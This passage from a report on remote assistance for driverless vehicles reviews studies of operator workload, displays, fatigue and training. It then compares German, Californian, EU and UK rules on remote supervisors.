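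Awareness suffered most during remote driving. The driving station had a narrow field of view, and participants made little use of the other cameras because those images were displayed at the other workstation. One participant wanted more information but felt that trusting the system was the only way to resolve the situation. The interviews showed that some workload ratings were low because participants had simply accepted whatever the system suggested. A low rating can therefore indicate either automation bias or an easy task.

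Some participants were bored after an hour and a half, and several expected the job to become boring in the long run. Andersson and colleagues conclude that operators will inevitably lose track of events at times, and that designers should focus on helping them catch up when needed.

Participants were less bothered by moving between monitoring, assisting and driving than the researchers had expected, and described these changes as a natural part of the work. This was their impression, not a measurement of how long they needed to understand each new scene. All the lorries also used the same route, so the places were familiar. An assistant in a large robotaxi pool may switch from a street in Austin to one in San Francisco, where the layout and local rules are different.

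Andersson and colleagues designed the study to explore what operators need, and it could not establish a safe number of vehicles. Every participant supervised ten lorries, so there are no results for smaller or larger numbers. Eleven of the 15 participants worked on developing automated driving or remote operation. These eleven probably understood the system's messages better than a new recruit would, and may have been more inclined to believe in it. Participants had about 15 minutes of introduction and practice, so they may have performed worse than trained staff would.

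Fifteen people also make too few decisions to detect rare mistakes. If nobody fails in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If every participant had faced the four events that required action and handled them correctly, those 60 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of 5 per cent. In the earlier fleet of 100 vehicles with 1,200 requests a day, that would mean 60 mistakes a day.

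### One to four requests at once

Colley and colleagues varied the load from one to four simultaneous requests. Participants rated their workload on 20-point scales. The software also recorded how far each vehicle strayed from the middle of its lane, which the researchers used as a rough measure of guidance quality. The table shows this deviation relative to its value with one request, which is set at 100.

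| Requests at once | Average workload | Deviation from the lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 117 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 134 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 125 |

Workload and deviation were both significantly higher with two, three or four requests than with one, so even a second vehicle made participants guide each vehicle less accurately. As the number of requests rose, participants also missed more of them, and stopped vehicles waited longer for instructions. With four requests, these waits were longest and varied most between participants, so a limit on requests based on the average operator could be too high for many others.

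Part of the rise in missed requests comes from the study's design. Participants had 120 seconds in total however many vehicles needed them, so with four vehicles they had 30 seconds for each. Testing participants with one vehicle and a 30-second limit would separate the effect of divided attention from the effect of having less time.

Eye tracking showed that when there were several requests, participants spent slightly more than 60 per cent of their viewing time on the vehicle they were guiding, about 30 per cent on a smaller picture of a second vehicle, and only a few per cent on the list of waiting requests. One participant suggested that the main view should switch to the most urgent case after a short warning. This would help operators prioritise, but it would also interrupt them in the middle of a scene.

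Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three requests may be an appropriate range and that satisfaction peaked at two. However, their figures show higher satisfaction with one request, which scored −0.86 against 0.47 for two on a scale where lower is better. Judging by the other averages, the 0.47 appears to be missing a minus sign, but −0.47 would still be a worse score than −0.86.

### Three to nine vehicles on one screen

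A person may be able to monitor more vehicles than she can help. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, Bogg and Birrell (2025) note that earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12. They attribute much of the disagreement to studies that mixed monitoring with helping. Their own experiment, which also tested the amber alert, had participants only monitor vehicles, between three and nine at a time.

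Participants had the best situation awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With three, they tended to micromanage and called for help when the vehicle did not need it, so having too little to do can cause errors as well as boredom.

Accounts of how participants performed with nine vehicles conflict. The paper's abstract says they could temporarily manage surges of up to nine without a significant loss of performance. Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) states that performance "dropped considerably" at nine, and gives five as the number one person can safely monitor. Both could be true if average performance fell but the differences were not statistically significant among the 24 participants, though "considerably" would then be too strong.

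Coventry University reports that participants took 13 seconds on average to respond. The display may partly explain this figure, because its amber alert appeared once a vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. If timing began when the vehicle stopped, many participants may have waited for the alert.

Other features of the experiment make it hard to apply the result to a real fleet. As Bogg and Birrell explain in their later paper, about once every ten minutes each vehicle had an event designed to prompt an intervention. With nine vehicles, that meant one every 67 seconds. If each vehicle needed help only once every two hours, nine would produce an event about every 13 minutes. At that rate, boredom might be a greater problem than overload, and 15-minute trials are too short to show how well an assistant would stay vigilant over a morning.

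All the vehicles shared one screen in equal sections, so participants with nine vehicles had smaller pictures as well as more of them. A second screen might therefore remove some of the difficulty of handling nine vehicles.

Neither experiment supports a general limit on vehicles per operator. Five was the best number to watch when the vehicles had frequent problems and someone else did the helping, while Colley's participants guided vehicles less well with two than with one. An operator who both watches and helps would have to stop watching her other vehicles whenever one needed close attention. In a pooled service without continuous monitoring, the limit on watching doesn't apply, and the number of sessions open at once matters more than the number of vehicles on the road.

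### Shifts, breaks and fatigue

The companies' letters to Senator Markey describe how they try to keep operators attentive. Five gave details of working hours or breaks:

| Company | Working time | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating three and four days a week | Lunch and additional breaks |
| May Mobility | Day shifts with 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
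| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, on at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |
| Waymo | Typically nine-hour shifts, including overnight | Agents can log out when tired |
| Zoox | Not given | Regular breaks and lunch |

Several companies also restrict distractions. Interiano writes that Aurora limits irrelevant conversation and personal devices around its specialists, who must leave their workstations during breaks. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor. May Mobility keeps phones out of sight and reach and blocks general web browsing and video streaming on its workstations. These rules remove some causes of inattention, but an operator's mind may still wander when she has only uneventful screens to watch.

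Mackworth's participants declined within half an hour, well before May Mobility's 75 minutes are up. If Tesla's operators spread their three breaks evenly, they would work for almost two hours at a stretch. This comparison best fits people who watch vehicles continuously. An assistant who answers a new request every few minutes has a more varied task, so her vigilance may decline more slowly. A company that moved its staff from answering requests to watching fixed sets of vehicles would have reason to shorten the time between breaks.

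Long and overnight shifts also tire assistants. Aurora's 12-hour shifts mean fewer handovers, but someone may have to judge an unusual road closure in the eleventh hour of a night shift. Waymo's staff in the Philippines could cover American nights during their own daytime, but the specialists who handle collisions and emergency services all work in the United States. Someone on a night shift will therefore probably handle a crash there in the early hours.

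Companies also rely on staff to report fatigue, because an operator can become tired between scheduled breaks. Aurora requires training in fatigue management, offers time off for fatigue and forbids retaliation against anyone who reports it. According to DuPuis, May Mobility's agents complete a questionnaire before every shift about whether they are well rested, followed by a manager's assessment. Agents who are too tired to continue stop work immediately, without being disciplined.

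Tesla's approach gives operators mixed incentives. Steakley writes that software detects inattention and that operators who report symptoms of fatigue need not continue. But she also writes that drowsiness leads to immediate removal from duty and may lead to dismissal. An operator who isn't sure whether she is tired or already drowsy may prefer not to report her symptoms.

Waymo makes stopping easier, because an agent who logs out receives no more requests until she reconnects. This works well when colleagues are free. During a surge, when she most needs a rest, she would know that every vehicle she declined would wait longer.

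These are the companies' own descriptions of their policies, and none of the letters includes results showing whether the policies work. Some companies already collect much of the data needed to find out. Waymo measures the correctness and handling time of its agents' answers, and May Mobility records its agents' screens throughout their shifts. They could compare answers from the first and last hours of a shift, before and after breaks, and on quiet days and during surges.

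## Displays, controls and training that speed up understanding

A well-rested operator still has to find out why the vehicle stopped, look at its surroundings, learn what happened before she connected, enter an answer and check how the vehicle responds. The design of her workplace affects how long each step takes. Researchers have built several prototypes, but few have measured whether a particular display or control makes operators faster or more accurate.

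### The DLR workplace

*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-screen prototype from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Three screens in the top row show video from the vehicle's cameras. The row below shows the vehicle's technical state on the left, a list of requests in the centre and a map on the right. The operator enters her answer on a touchscreen at the bottom.

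A new request appears in the central list with the vehicle's identity, its position and the problem. When the operator clicks "Accept", the request moves to a table of current tasks, and she can see the vehicle's video, map position and technical details. The workplace also suggests a type of answer, such as "Give Clearance" or "Set Waypoints". She enters the answer, and the vehicle carries it out and resumes driving by itself.

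Forty-one people tried the workplace in a simulator, and Schrank and colleagues analysed the 34 complete data sets. These participants were 23 to 31 years old and had the technical qualifications that German law requires for the job. They acted as remote assistants for shuttle buses and handled three kinds of request. The table gives their average times when they had no other task.

| Situation | Answer needed | Time to accept the request | Time from acceptance to completion |
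|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle reflects the surrounding buildings | Clearance to drive on | 7.1 seconds | 33.4 seconds |
| A parked vehicle blocks the lane | Waypoints through the oncoming lane | 7.6 seconds | 50.8 seconds |
| The road is closed | A choice among suggested routes | 6.4 seconds | 46.3 seconds |

The completion time includes looking at the scene, deciding and entering the answer. Clearance was quickest partly because it took fewer steps, although the simulated scenes also differed in length. The two times total 41 to 58 seconds per request, less than the 60 seconds assumed in the earlier queueing examples.

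Participants then repeated the requests while listening to a new digit every five seconds. They had to say whether it matched the previous digit or, in a harder version, the digit before that. This task stood in for other demands on an operator's attention, such as a second vehicle. Participants took 6.8 seconds (about 17 per cent) longer to complete a request with the harder version than with the easier one. They also rated their situation awareness lower and their workload higher. But they accepted new requests just as quickly, so a manager who measured only how quickly operators accepted requests would miss the extra load. Schrank and colleagues suggest having someone else talk to passengers.

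The trials without a digit task are harder to compare with the rest because every participant did them first. Participants were about three seconds faster with the easier digit task than with none, but the difference was not statistically significant, and practice could explain it.

Participants gave the workplace 76 out of 100 for usability, between "good" and "excellent" on a common interpretation of the scale. Qualified beginners could complete routine requests in under a minute, but the experimenter had already guided each of them through all three situations, so the times do not show how long they would need to understand an unfamiliar scene. Schrank and colleagues did not report how many answers were wrong. They also tested only one layout, so they could not determine whether seven screens are better than one. Colley and colleagues report that participants in a test of an earlier version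 said one monitor would be enough.

### Finding out why the vehicle stopped

An operator who gets a short description of a problem, as in the DLR request list, still has to find it in the video. The software could mark it there. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) describe a tablet interface they designed at the University of Haifa, which draws a red circle around the police cars blocking a vehicle's way. They expected such marks to improve awareness and shorten reactions, but did not measure either effect.

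*Far Out* (Graf, 2024), a dissertation at LMU Munich, presents software designed to help an operator quickly recognise what has caused a request or might soon cause one. Graf's user study examined situation awareness and how long operators needed to take over a vehicle. Taking over a vehicle is a different task from answering a query from it, so a remote assistant might benefit less from the software.

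Some experts see little need for the vehicle to explain itself. Wolf and Diermeyer asked nine experts to rate 57 pieces of information as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2) at each stage of an intervention. Among the four who considered remote assistance, the average rating was 0.50 for an explanation from the vehicle and 0.75 for a score showing the vehicle's confidence. The display that Wolf and Diermeyer later tested included only items that averaged at least 1, so it left out both.

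These ratings applied to information shown permanently on the screen. The five experts who considered remote driving rated an explanation 1.40 during the handover to the operator and 0.60 once she was driving. Their answers suggest that an explanation could appear when the operator connects and disappear once she has read it. Five experts are too few to justify much more than testing the idea.

Marking the cause could also mislead an operator. At the burst water main, a red circle around the repair van would draw her attention away from the worker directing traffic. If the software had mistaken the dark patch for a hole, it would mark the patch and suggest ways around it. Tener and Lanir assume that the vehicle can usually identify why it has stopped, and their design offers a full list of commands for when it cannot. Neither Tener and Lanir nor Wolf and Diermeyer tested how often operators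 follow a wrong mark.

### Seeing the surroundings

Operators consistently ask for a wide view. Wolf and Diermeyer cite interviews by Graf and Hussmann that produced 80 requirements for remote operation, later reduced to 20. Colley and colleagues list a 360-degree view, the vehicle's position and the applicable traffic rules among them. Six of Tener and Lanir's 14 participants wanted an all-round view, including the rear camera for a U-turn, and five wanted cameras they could control.

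An operator who controls the cameras needs time to choose each view. Graf tested a system that uses the operator's head position and the region she is looking at to predict which camera she needs, so she can look around without using her hands. This could save time when she already knows where to look, but it would not help her find a hazard in a direction she had not thought to check. A fixed set of views might reveal such a hazard.

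Another solution is to combine the data from all the sensors into a single picture. Tener and Lanir's tablet shows the vehicle from outside, with the street around it, much as a driving game does. All their participants found this view helpful, but one who had developed such systems doubted that sensors could produce it, because laser scanners have a limited range and other objects block their beams. This participant had built something similar and found that its users stopped looking at the camera feeds.

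Operators who rely on such a view see the street as the vehicle has interpreted it. An object the vehicle has overlooked may be missing from the picture. If the vehicle has classed the worker at the burst main as an ordinary pedestrian, the picture may show a standing figure with no raised hand. The operator is there to notice what the vehicle has misunderstood, so she needs the original video beside the reconstruction. Three of Tener and Lanir's participants worried that a game-like display might make operators less careful.

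Sound can reveal things outside the picture, such as a siren or a shout. The four remote assistance experts rated outside sound 1.50 on average, while 36 people who later tried Wolf and Diermeyer's display rated it 0.64. Those 36 had clicked through photographs of a quiet neighbourhood, where sound would not have helped, so their low rating is weak evidence of how useful sound would be on a real street.

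### Learning what happened earlier

Tener and Lanir's interface shows the operator some of what she missed. A bar at the top displays traffic signs from earlier parts of the road and warnings about what lies ahead, such as a traffic jam. One participant found the signs very useful because an operator is "landing from nowhere". The signs can show her a speed limit that is no longer on camera, but not what other people have been doing.

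A replay of the seconds before the stop could do that. None of the studies described here tested one, and the 57 items that Wolf and Diermeyer's experts rated did not include one. Whether it would help probably depends on its length. Suppose the worker at the burst main changes the direction of traffic every 40 seconds. A recording of the last ten seconds would include a change only a quarter of the time. A recording of the last 40 seconds would always include one, and the operator could watch it in ten seconds at four times normal speed. If she watched the live video instead, she would wait 20 seconds on average for the next change.

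The replay would therefore save her about ten seconds if the taxi had the worker in view for long enough. But his gestures would be harder to read at that speed, and the live scene could change while she watched the recording. The software could play the recording in a small window beside the live video, but she would have to divide her attention between them.

A shorter recording may be enough for other questions, such as whether a school bus has its lights flashing. A single picture may catch the lights between flashes, but two or three seconds of video should show them. It is unknown whether a replay would have changed the agent's answer in the Austin school bus case.

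Researchers could test replay of earlier events by giving operators the same unfamiliar scenes with and without it, then comparing their times and mistakes. They would need some scenes where earlier events matter and some where they don't, because a replay that helps in the first kind will only slow the operator down in the second.

### Expressing an answer

After deciding, the operator needs a quick way to enter her answer. In the roadworks study by Colley and colleagues, all 23 participants used three ways of answering: choosing a proposed path, placing waypoints and dragging out a line. The table gives averages over all numbers of requests. The last column shows how far vehicles strayed from the middle of the lane, relative to the result for proposed paths.

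| Way of answering | Workload, out of 20 | Usability, out of 100 | Deviation from the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a proposed path | 6.1 | 82 | 100 |
| Placing waypoints | 8.0 | 65 | 138 |
| Dragging out a line | 9.7 | 58 | 135 |

Participants clearly preferred the proposed paths and least liked dragging out a line. The choice of method mattered more as the number of simultaneous requests grew. With four at once, participants missed far more requests when they had to drag out a line. Vehicles waited least with proposed paths, whatever the number of requests.

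Participants in Colley and colleagues' study were most satisfied with proposed paths, which scored −1.20, compared with −0.52 for waypoints and −0.01 for dragging. Lower scores mean higher satisfaction on their scale, although they write in their abstract that proposed paths led to lower satisfaction.

The comparison favours proposed paths because the software always offered at least one suitable path, so participants never had to recognise that all the proposals were wrong. The results therefore show how much effort a good proposal saves, but not how often operators would accept a bad one, which is the danger of automation bias. Colley and colleagues recommend proposed paths as the usual method, with waypoints for when none of the proposals is suitable.

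Tener and Lanir's interface relies mainly on commands such as "Bypass from Left" and "Reroute". The operator sees a short list of commands that fit the situation and can open the full list if she needs another. She can also draw a route on a map, or select an object and tell the vehicle whether it is fixed, moving or safe to drive over. The prototype had 175 linked screens for three situations: police blocking the road, a static obstacle, and a junction where the vehicle had to join heavy traffic.

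The 14 participants tried it during video calls of about 90 minutes. Twelve had operated unmanned ground vehicles, at least eight of them during military service, and the other two had helped develop remote operation systems. All but one considered commands a realistic and desirable way to guide a vehicle. They gave it an overall usability score of 2.8 on a scale where 1 is best and 7 is worst, almost the same as the average for 21 other studies. They rated the quality of the information somewhat worse than that average.

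Four participants would have preferred a steering wheel and pedals at the busy junction. One wanted the vehicle to react immediately and to be able to change her mind, for example if a motorcycle appeared. She objected to drawing a route there because she would have to "create something static in a dynamic world". Commands and drawn routes work better for getting around a parked van than for entering a gap in moving traffic, because the gap may close before the vehicle can use it.

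Tener and Lanir expect commands to be quicker and safer than remote driving, but they reported no task times or error rates and left the comparison with remote driving to a later experiment. They acknowledge that the operator may still have to watch until the vehicle has finished, which would reduce any time saved. Experienced operators in their study found the approach acceptable, although several points confused them.

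### Checking that the vehicle understood

One of the confusing commands was "Progress Slowly", which five of Tener and Lanir's participants wanted to be clearer. An operator who expects the vehicle to move two metres may approve the command and then see the vehicle roll ten metres into a junction. One participant asked whether the vehicle would travel a fixed distance and stop, and suggested that the screen should show how far it will go.

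A projected path can show the operator how the vehicle has interpreted her answer. At the burst main, she might choose to pass the van on the left, and the taxi could then show its planned path through the oncoming lane and back. If the path ended beside the van instead of beyond it, she could cancel the command. Wolf and Diermeyer's experts gave such a display an average rating of 1.75 for remote assistance, and the 36 people who tried it gave it 1.56. Both groups rated it close to necessary, but Wolf and Diermeyer did not test whether it prevented mistakes.

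Graf's "predictive corridor" shows where the vehicle will be and the area it would still travel through if the connection failed. It could help an operator avoid places where a lost connection would leave the vehicle blocking the road. It matters most in remote driving, where every command depends on the connection.

The operator also has to know who is in control. Tener and Lanir's screen always shows whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control, but one participant thought that control had passed to the passenger. New operators may need an explanation of labels that designers consider obvious.

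When the software asks the operator a factual question, it could show the consequence of her answer before accepting it. If she answers "no" when asked whether a school bus's signals are active, the screen might show that the vehicle will treat them as inactive and drive past. This would give her another chance to notice that she misread the question, but it would add a click and a second or two. If the message appeared after every answer, she would probably start confirming it without reading, so it is best reserved for answers that could lead to serious harm.

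### When more information slows the operator down

Operators ask for many kinds of information, and each takes time to read. Wolf and Diermeyer's experts rejected about half of the 57 items, leaving 29 on the resulting display. At half a second each, an operator would need almost 15 seconds to check them all. Four of the 36 people who tried the display said it contained too much for the task.

Suppose an item on the screen takes one second to read and saves 20 seconds in one request out of 50. A remote assistant who reads it on every request spends 50 seconds to save 20, but she spends only one second if the software shows it only when it helps. An item that prevents a dangerous mistake may be worth reading every time, but the display should make it hard to miss. Three of Tener and Lanir's participants warned that the video attracts so much attention that an operator may overlook a warning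 at the edge of the screen.

Wolf and Diermeyer tested a display that hid some items while the vehicle drove itself and showed them again when it needed help. All 36 participants first used a version that always showed every item, then the changing version. They had to guide a vehicle about 50 metres by clicking on the road in photographs.

| | All items throughout | Fewer items during self-driving |
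|---|---|---|
| Average time | 76.7 seconds | 64.8 seconds |
| Usability, out of 100 | 68.5 | 76.6 |
| Clicks in the wrong place, all participants | 10 | 14 |
| Participants who preferred it | 4 | 11 |

The remaining 21 participants liked both versions or saw no difference. The time and usability results were statistically significant, but they do not establish that the changing display was better. Everyone used it second, in the same scene, so they already knew where to click. The two displays were also identical while participants guided the vehicle, so practice probably explains most of the time saved. Half the participants would have had to start with the changing display to separate its effect from that of practice.

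The ratings from the same study show that people judge information by their task. Participants rated several vehicle details, such as open doors and the gear, higher than the experts did, while the experts gave higher ratings to the map, the interior camera and connection quality. A robotaxi operator may need the interior camera when a passenger is ill but ignore it when a van blocks the road. This is a reason to adapt the display to the type of request as well as the stage of the intervention.

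### Training

Training can reduce the time an operator spends looking for information, even if the display stays the same. Some of Colley and colleagues' participants asked for ways to reverse the vehicle and to jump to the end of its path, although the interface already had both functions. They had practised until they felt confident, but they evidently had not learned or remembered everything the interface could do.

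Companies train their staff for much longer than researchers train participants. Motional's programme takes about 60 days, whereas participants at the DLR workplace explored the screens for five to ten minutes before the experimenter guided them through the tasks. The experimental results therefore mostly reflect how beginners perform, and trained operators should find the right camera or command faster.

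May Mobility's simulations of real sessions let a trainee face a scene that caused difficulty, give a different answer and see what happens. They are especially useful for rare situations, which a trainee might not meet in months of ordinary work. However, if an agent wrongly approved a plan and no incident followed, that session may never be chosen for simulation.

Supervised practice covers what simulations leave out. The trainee answers real requests while an experienced operator watches and can correct her answers before they go to the vehicle. She learns to cope with poor pictures, interruptions and a growing queue. The supervisor can also ask her what she noticed and what she expects to happen next. Her replies may show that a correct answer was a lucky guess, which a record of her answers would not.

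It is not known how much any of this reduces errors. The companies have not published operators' error rates before and after training, or under different kinds of training. Waymo checks its agents' answers and retrains agents after a mistake, so it should have some of the data. A simple before-and-after comparison would still be hard to interpret, because an agent who has just made a rare mistake would probably do better next time even without retraining.

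A good test would need many unsafe plans. Suppose a new course raised the share of unsafe plans that operators catch from 80 to 90 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, a company would need about 200 unsafe plans for operators who took the course and 200 for those who did not. In the earlier example, an operator saw one unsafe plan about every two hours, so each group would have to work about 400 hours in total.

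A simulator could present the same number of dangerous plans within a few days. But operators who see one dangerous plan after another will start to look for them, and may catch more than they would on an ordinary shift. The company would have to mix in many safe plans, which would make the test longer but closer to the real job.

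## What laws and standards require of remote assistants

Germany and California both regulate remote assistants for driverless vehicles. German law mainly requires a qualified person to judge the manoeuvres that a vehicle proposes, while California's rules mainly cover how the service is run, including training, staffing and calls from emergency crews.

The United States had no federal standard for remote assistance when Senator Markey's office reported in 2026. By then, his inquiry had become a dispute over where assistants should work, which driving licence they need and what companies should disclose.

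### Germany's technical supervision

In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in regular service within approved operating areas. The Bundestag bill cited the lack of harmonised international rules as the reason for national ones. The amended act created a role called technical supervision (*Technische Aufsicht*), which a natural person must hold.

In the wording proposed by a committee of the Deutscher Bundestag, that person's first duty is to assess an alternative manoeuvre and enable the vehicle to carry it out. Under the 2021 act, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first enter a minimal risk condition. The vehicle then proposes a way to continue and sends data about the scene. At the burst water main, the taxi might propose crossing a solid line to pass the repair van.

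The supervisor must release the manoeuvre if the vehicle has signalled the need for it, the data allow her to assess the situation, and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. A supervisor who connects to a vehicle on an unfamiliar street therefore has a legal reason to withhold release until she understands the scene. If the van hides the far end of the lane, she may conclude that the data are insufficient. The act leaves that judgement to her and does not prescribe camera views or a minimum viewing time.

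The vehicle must also refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. This resembles the check the American companies describe, and is just as unlikely to correct a supervisor who misjudges a traffic rule.

Technical supervision is a form of remote assistance. Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren* explains that the supervisor may approve or specify manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle, while the vehicle plans and executes all steering itself. A separate German ordinance, in force since December 2025, covers remote driving.

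### Who may supervise, and what they must record

The German transport ministry's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance last amended in May 2026, sets the detailed requirements for technical supervisors. They need a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, and a driving licence for the class of vehicle. They must also complete the manufacturer's training and have no more than three penalty points.

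She may delegate work to others with the agreement of the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it. These people need at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, but no engineering degree. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year and give them a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. Anyone who releases manoeuvres needs the appropriate driving licence.

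An engineering degree probably does not help someone interpret a worker's hand signal. All participants in the German Aerospace Center's workplace study had the required technical qualifications, so the study could not show whether people without them would do worse. The annual practical test is closer to the job, especially if it includes unfamiliar streets as well as vehicle faults.

The ordinance requires the keeper to prove that someone can release manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle "zu jeder Zeit" (at all times) throughout the approved area, but it does not specify a number of vehicles per supervisor or a response time in seconds. The authority must revoke the approval if this constant availability is no longer assured. A keeper whose vehicles waited for hours, as Waymo's may have done in the San Francisco blackout, would have difficulty showing that it met the requirement, though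 a two-minute wait is harder to judge.

Before a supervisor ends a minimal risk condition, she must investigate what caused it and whether it was necessary, then document the result. If a vehicle defect caused it, she must take over the driving manually until the defect is repaired. If the stopped vehicle endangers or obstructs traffic, it must leave the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data.

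The investigation makes the supervisor less likely to send a vehicle on its way without knowing why it stopped, but it also makes other vehicles wait longer. A short form that the software fills in with the time, place and reason for the stop would shorten the delay, although she would have to check that the reason is correct.

German authorities can also obtain some of the figures that American companies withheld from Markey. To get a trial permit, a keeper must plan to supply data that include the number and periods of released manoeuvres. However, a technical supervisor must be on site throughout a trial of autonomous driving, so these figures cover people who have been following the vehicle, not operators who step into an unfamiliar scene. For vehicles in regular service, only the authorities may use the stored data, and only to check that the keeper meets the conditions of approval.

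The supervisor is an identifiable person, but the act mainly assigns duties to keepers, as Kleemann and Arzt (2021) note in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*. They add that a private owner could hardly fulfil these duties. The keeper must appoint the supervisor and provide the rooms and computer systems she needs. This is sensible because a supervisor cannot make up for poor video or a shortage of colleagues.

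Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, argues for lighter duties. It calls the full vehicle inspection every 90 days disproportionate and proposes that authorities retrieve register extracts themselves instead of requiring them from keepers and supervisors. Easing these duties would not affect how a supervisor assesses a manoeuvre.

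### California's rules

California approved its current rules on 28 April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes them as a comprehensive update. The DMV issues the permits for testing and commercial deployment.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets requirements for remote assistants. A company may assign a request only to someone it has trained and certified for that type of request. Training must cover the ADS, the tools and the procedure for escalating a case. The company must keep a list of the requests each assistant may answer. Waymo already described such a system to Markey, so this rule may require little change at Waymo.

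An assistant must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. This lets her act if she notices a mistake after approving a manoeuvre, provided she is still watching and has not returned to the pool. She must also be able to follow first responders' instructions, which may mean immobilising the vehicle, letting an official move it or getting it to move as the official directs.

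Remote drivers face much stricter requirements than remote assistants. The company must identify each driver to the DMV, which issues a permit. Drivers need three years with a valid licence, no more than one violation point, and no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone. They must also have no conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years. An assistant needs only training, certification and "a valid driver's license".

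The DMV originally proposed definitions of the two jobs that differed from those in SAE's J3016, but aligned them after the industry objected, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Someone who used a tool like Tesla's low-speed remote driving in a California test would need the permit. Whether a user of Waymo's 2 mph tool would need one depends on whether her prompt counts as performing part of the dynamic driving task.

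The different treatment of fatigue is harder to justify. A company must describe how it assesses and reduces fatigue among remote drivers, but the section on assistants has no such requirement. A tired driver can cause a crash more directly, but a tired assistant can still misread a school bus's signals. Extending the fatigue assessment to assistants would cost companies little if they already have the policies they described to Markey.

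California also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the ADS does not pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless testing and deployment, it must describe:

- what triggers a request, and the response times;
- the data that the assistant receives, and how they support situation awareness;
- the average and maximum latency, and the tests that show the service can cope with it;
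- the training of assistants.

A company must therefore give the DMV the kind of latency figures that Aurora and Tesla did not give Markey. The state does not set a maximum for latency or for how long a vehicle may wait. For testing, the company must also explain how it assigns requests and decides how many agents to have available. The DMV can then ask whether the plan covers a surge in requests, such as during a power cut, which a fixed ratio of vehicles to agents would not show.

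| | Germany: technical supervision | California: remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess and release proposed manoeuvres; deactivate the vehicle | Advise the vehicle; stop it; follow first responders' instructions |
| Qualifications | Technical qualification, manufacturer's training and licence; experience and yearly training for delegates | Certification for each type of request and a valid licence |
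| Vehicles per person | No fixed number | No fixed number; the company explains its staffing |
| Speed of help | Release possible at all times | Response times described in the safety case; 30 seconds for emergency officials |
| Records | Documented investigation of each minimal risk condition | Certification records; monthly reports of immobilised vehicles |

The California entries on staffing, certification and monthly reports come from the testing rules.

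### Thirty seconds for emergency crews

California's most specific deadline is for responding to emergency officials rather than vehicles requesting help. Since 1 July 2026, a company applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit for light vehicles has had to certify that it runs a dedicated phone line for these officials. Staff with situation awareness of the vehicle must answer within 30 seconds. Officials beside the vehicle must also be able to reach them within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device.

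This rule addresses a failure that occurred on Waymo's emergency line during the San Francisco blackout. A company can meet the deadline by reserving staff for the line, so that a surge of vehicle requests cannot occupy everyone.

The requirement for situation awareness is less clear because the rules do not define the term. In a pooled service, an officer may call about a vehicle that nobody was watching. The person who answers could pick up after ten seconds, find the vehicle on a map and still need another half minute to understand the scene. Inspectors could test situation awareness by asking that person to describe what is blocking the vehicle and where it could go.

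The company must also direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency official's message defining that area. The deadline would address Austin's complaint that Waymo's exclusion zone took effect too slowly after the shooting. But it covers only the company's instruction, and a car boxed in by traffic might take much longer to leave.

### What California's reports leave out

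Companies testing driverless vehicles in California must submit monthly reports of every "vehicle immobilization." This requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect. TÜV Rheinland's *USA* gives the effective date as 28 April 2026, so the requirement has applied since late August of that year.

The definition covers only a vehicle that has stopped in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so that someone must retrieve it or drive it. A car that waits ten minutes for an assistant and then drives away does not count. City officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes during the San Francisco blackout, but by Waymo's count someone had to retrieve or move a car only 64 times. Even if all 64 cars had been in active lanes, only about 4 per cent of the stoppages would have met the definition.

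The recording rules also focus on serious outcomes. Test vehicles must preserve sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a similar recorder for commercial vehicles. An unlawful pass without a collision, like the one in Austin, would not trigger such a recording. Anyone investigating an assistant's wrong answer would also need the prompt, the pictures on her screen and her reply, which sensor data do not contain.

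*New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that police can now cite companies for their vehicles' traffic violations. This lets police respond to some mistakes that cause no collision. The company receives the notice whether the software or an assistant made the mistake. The DMV can also respond proportionately to repeated failures by restricting a testing company's fleet size, area or hours without suspending its permit.

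### Rules elsewhere

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, provides for a "remote intervention operator", who may confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes but may not drive the vehicle. The role resembles German technical supervision, with the added safeguard that the vehicle is stationary when the operator decides.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of vehicles that travel without a responsible user on board. These operators are responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. That could require more than answering requests for help, because a vehicle may not detect its own problem. The act leaves much of the detail to regulations, and the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

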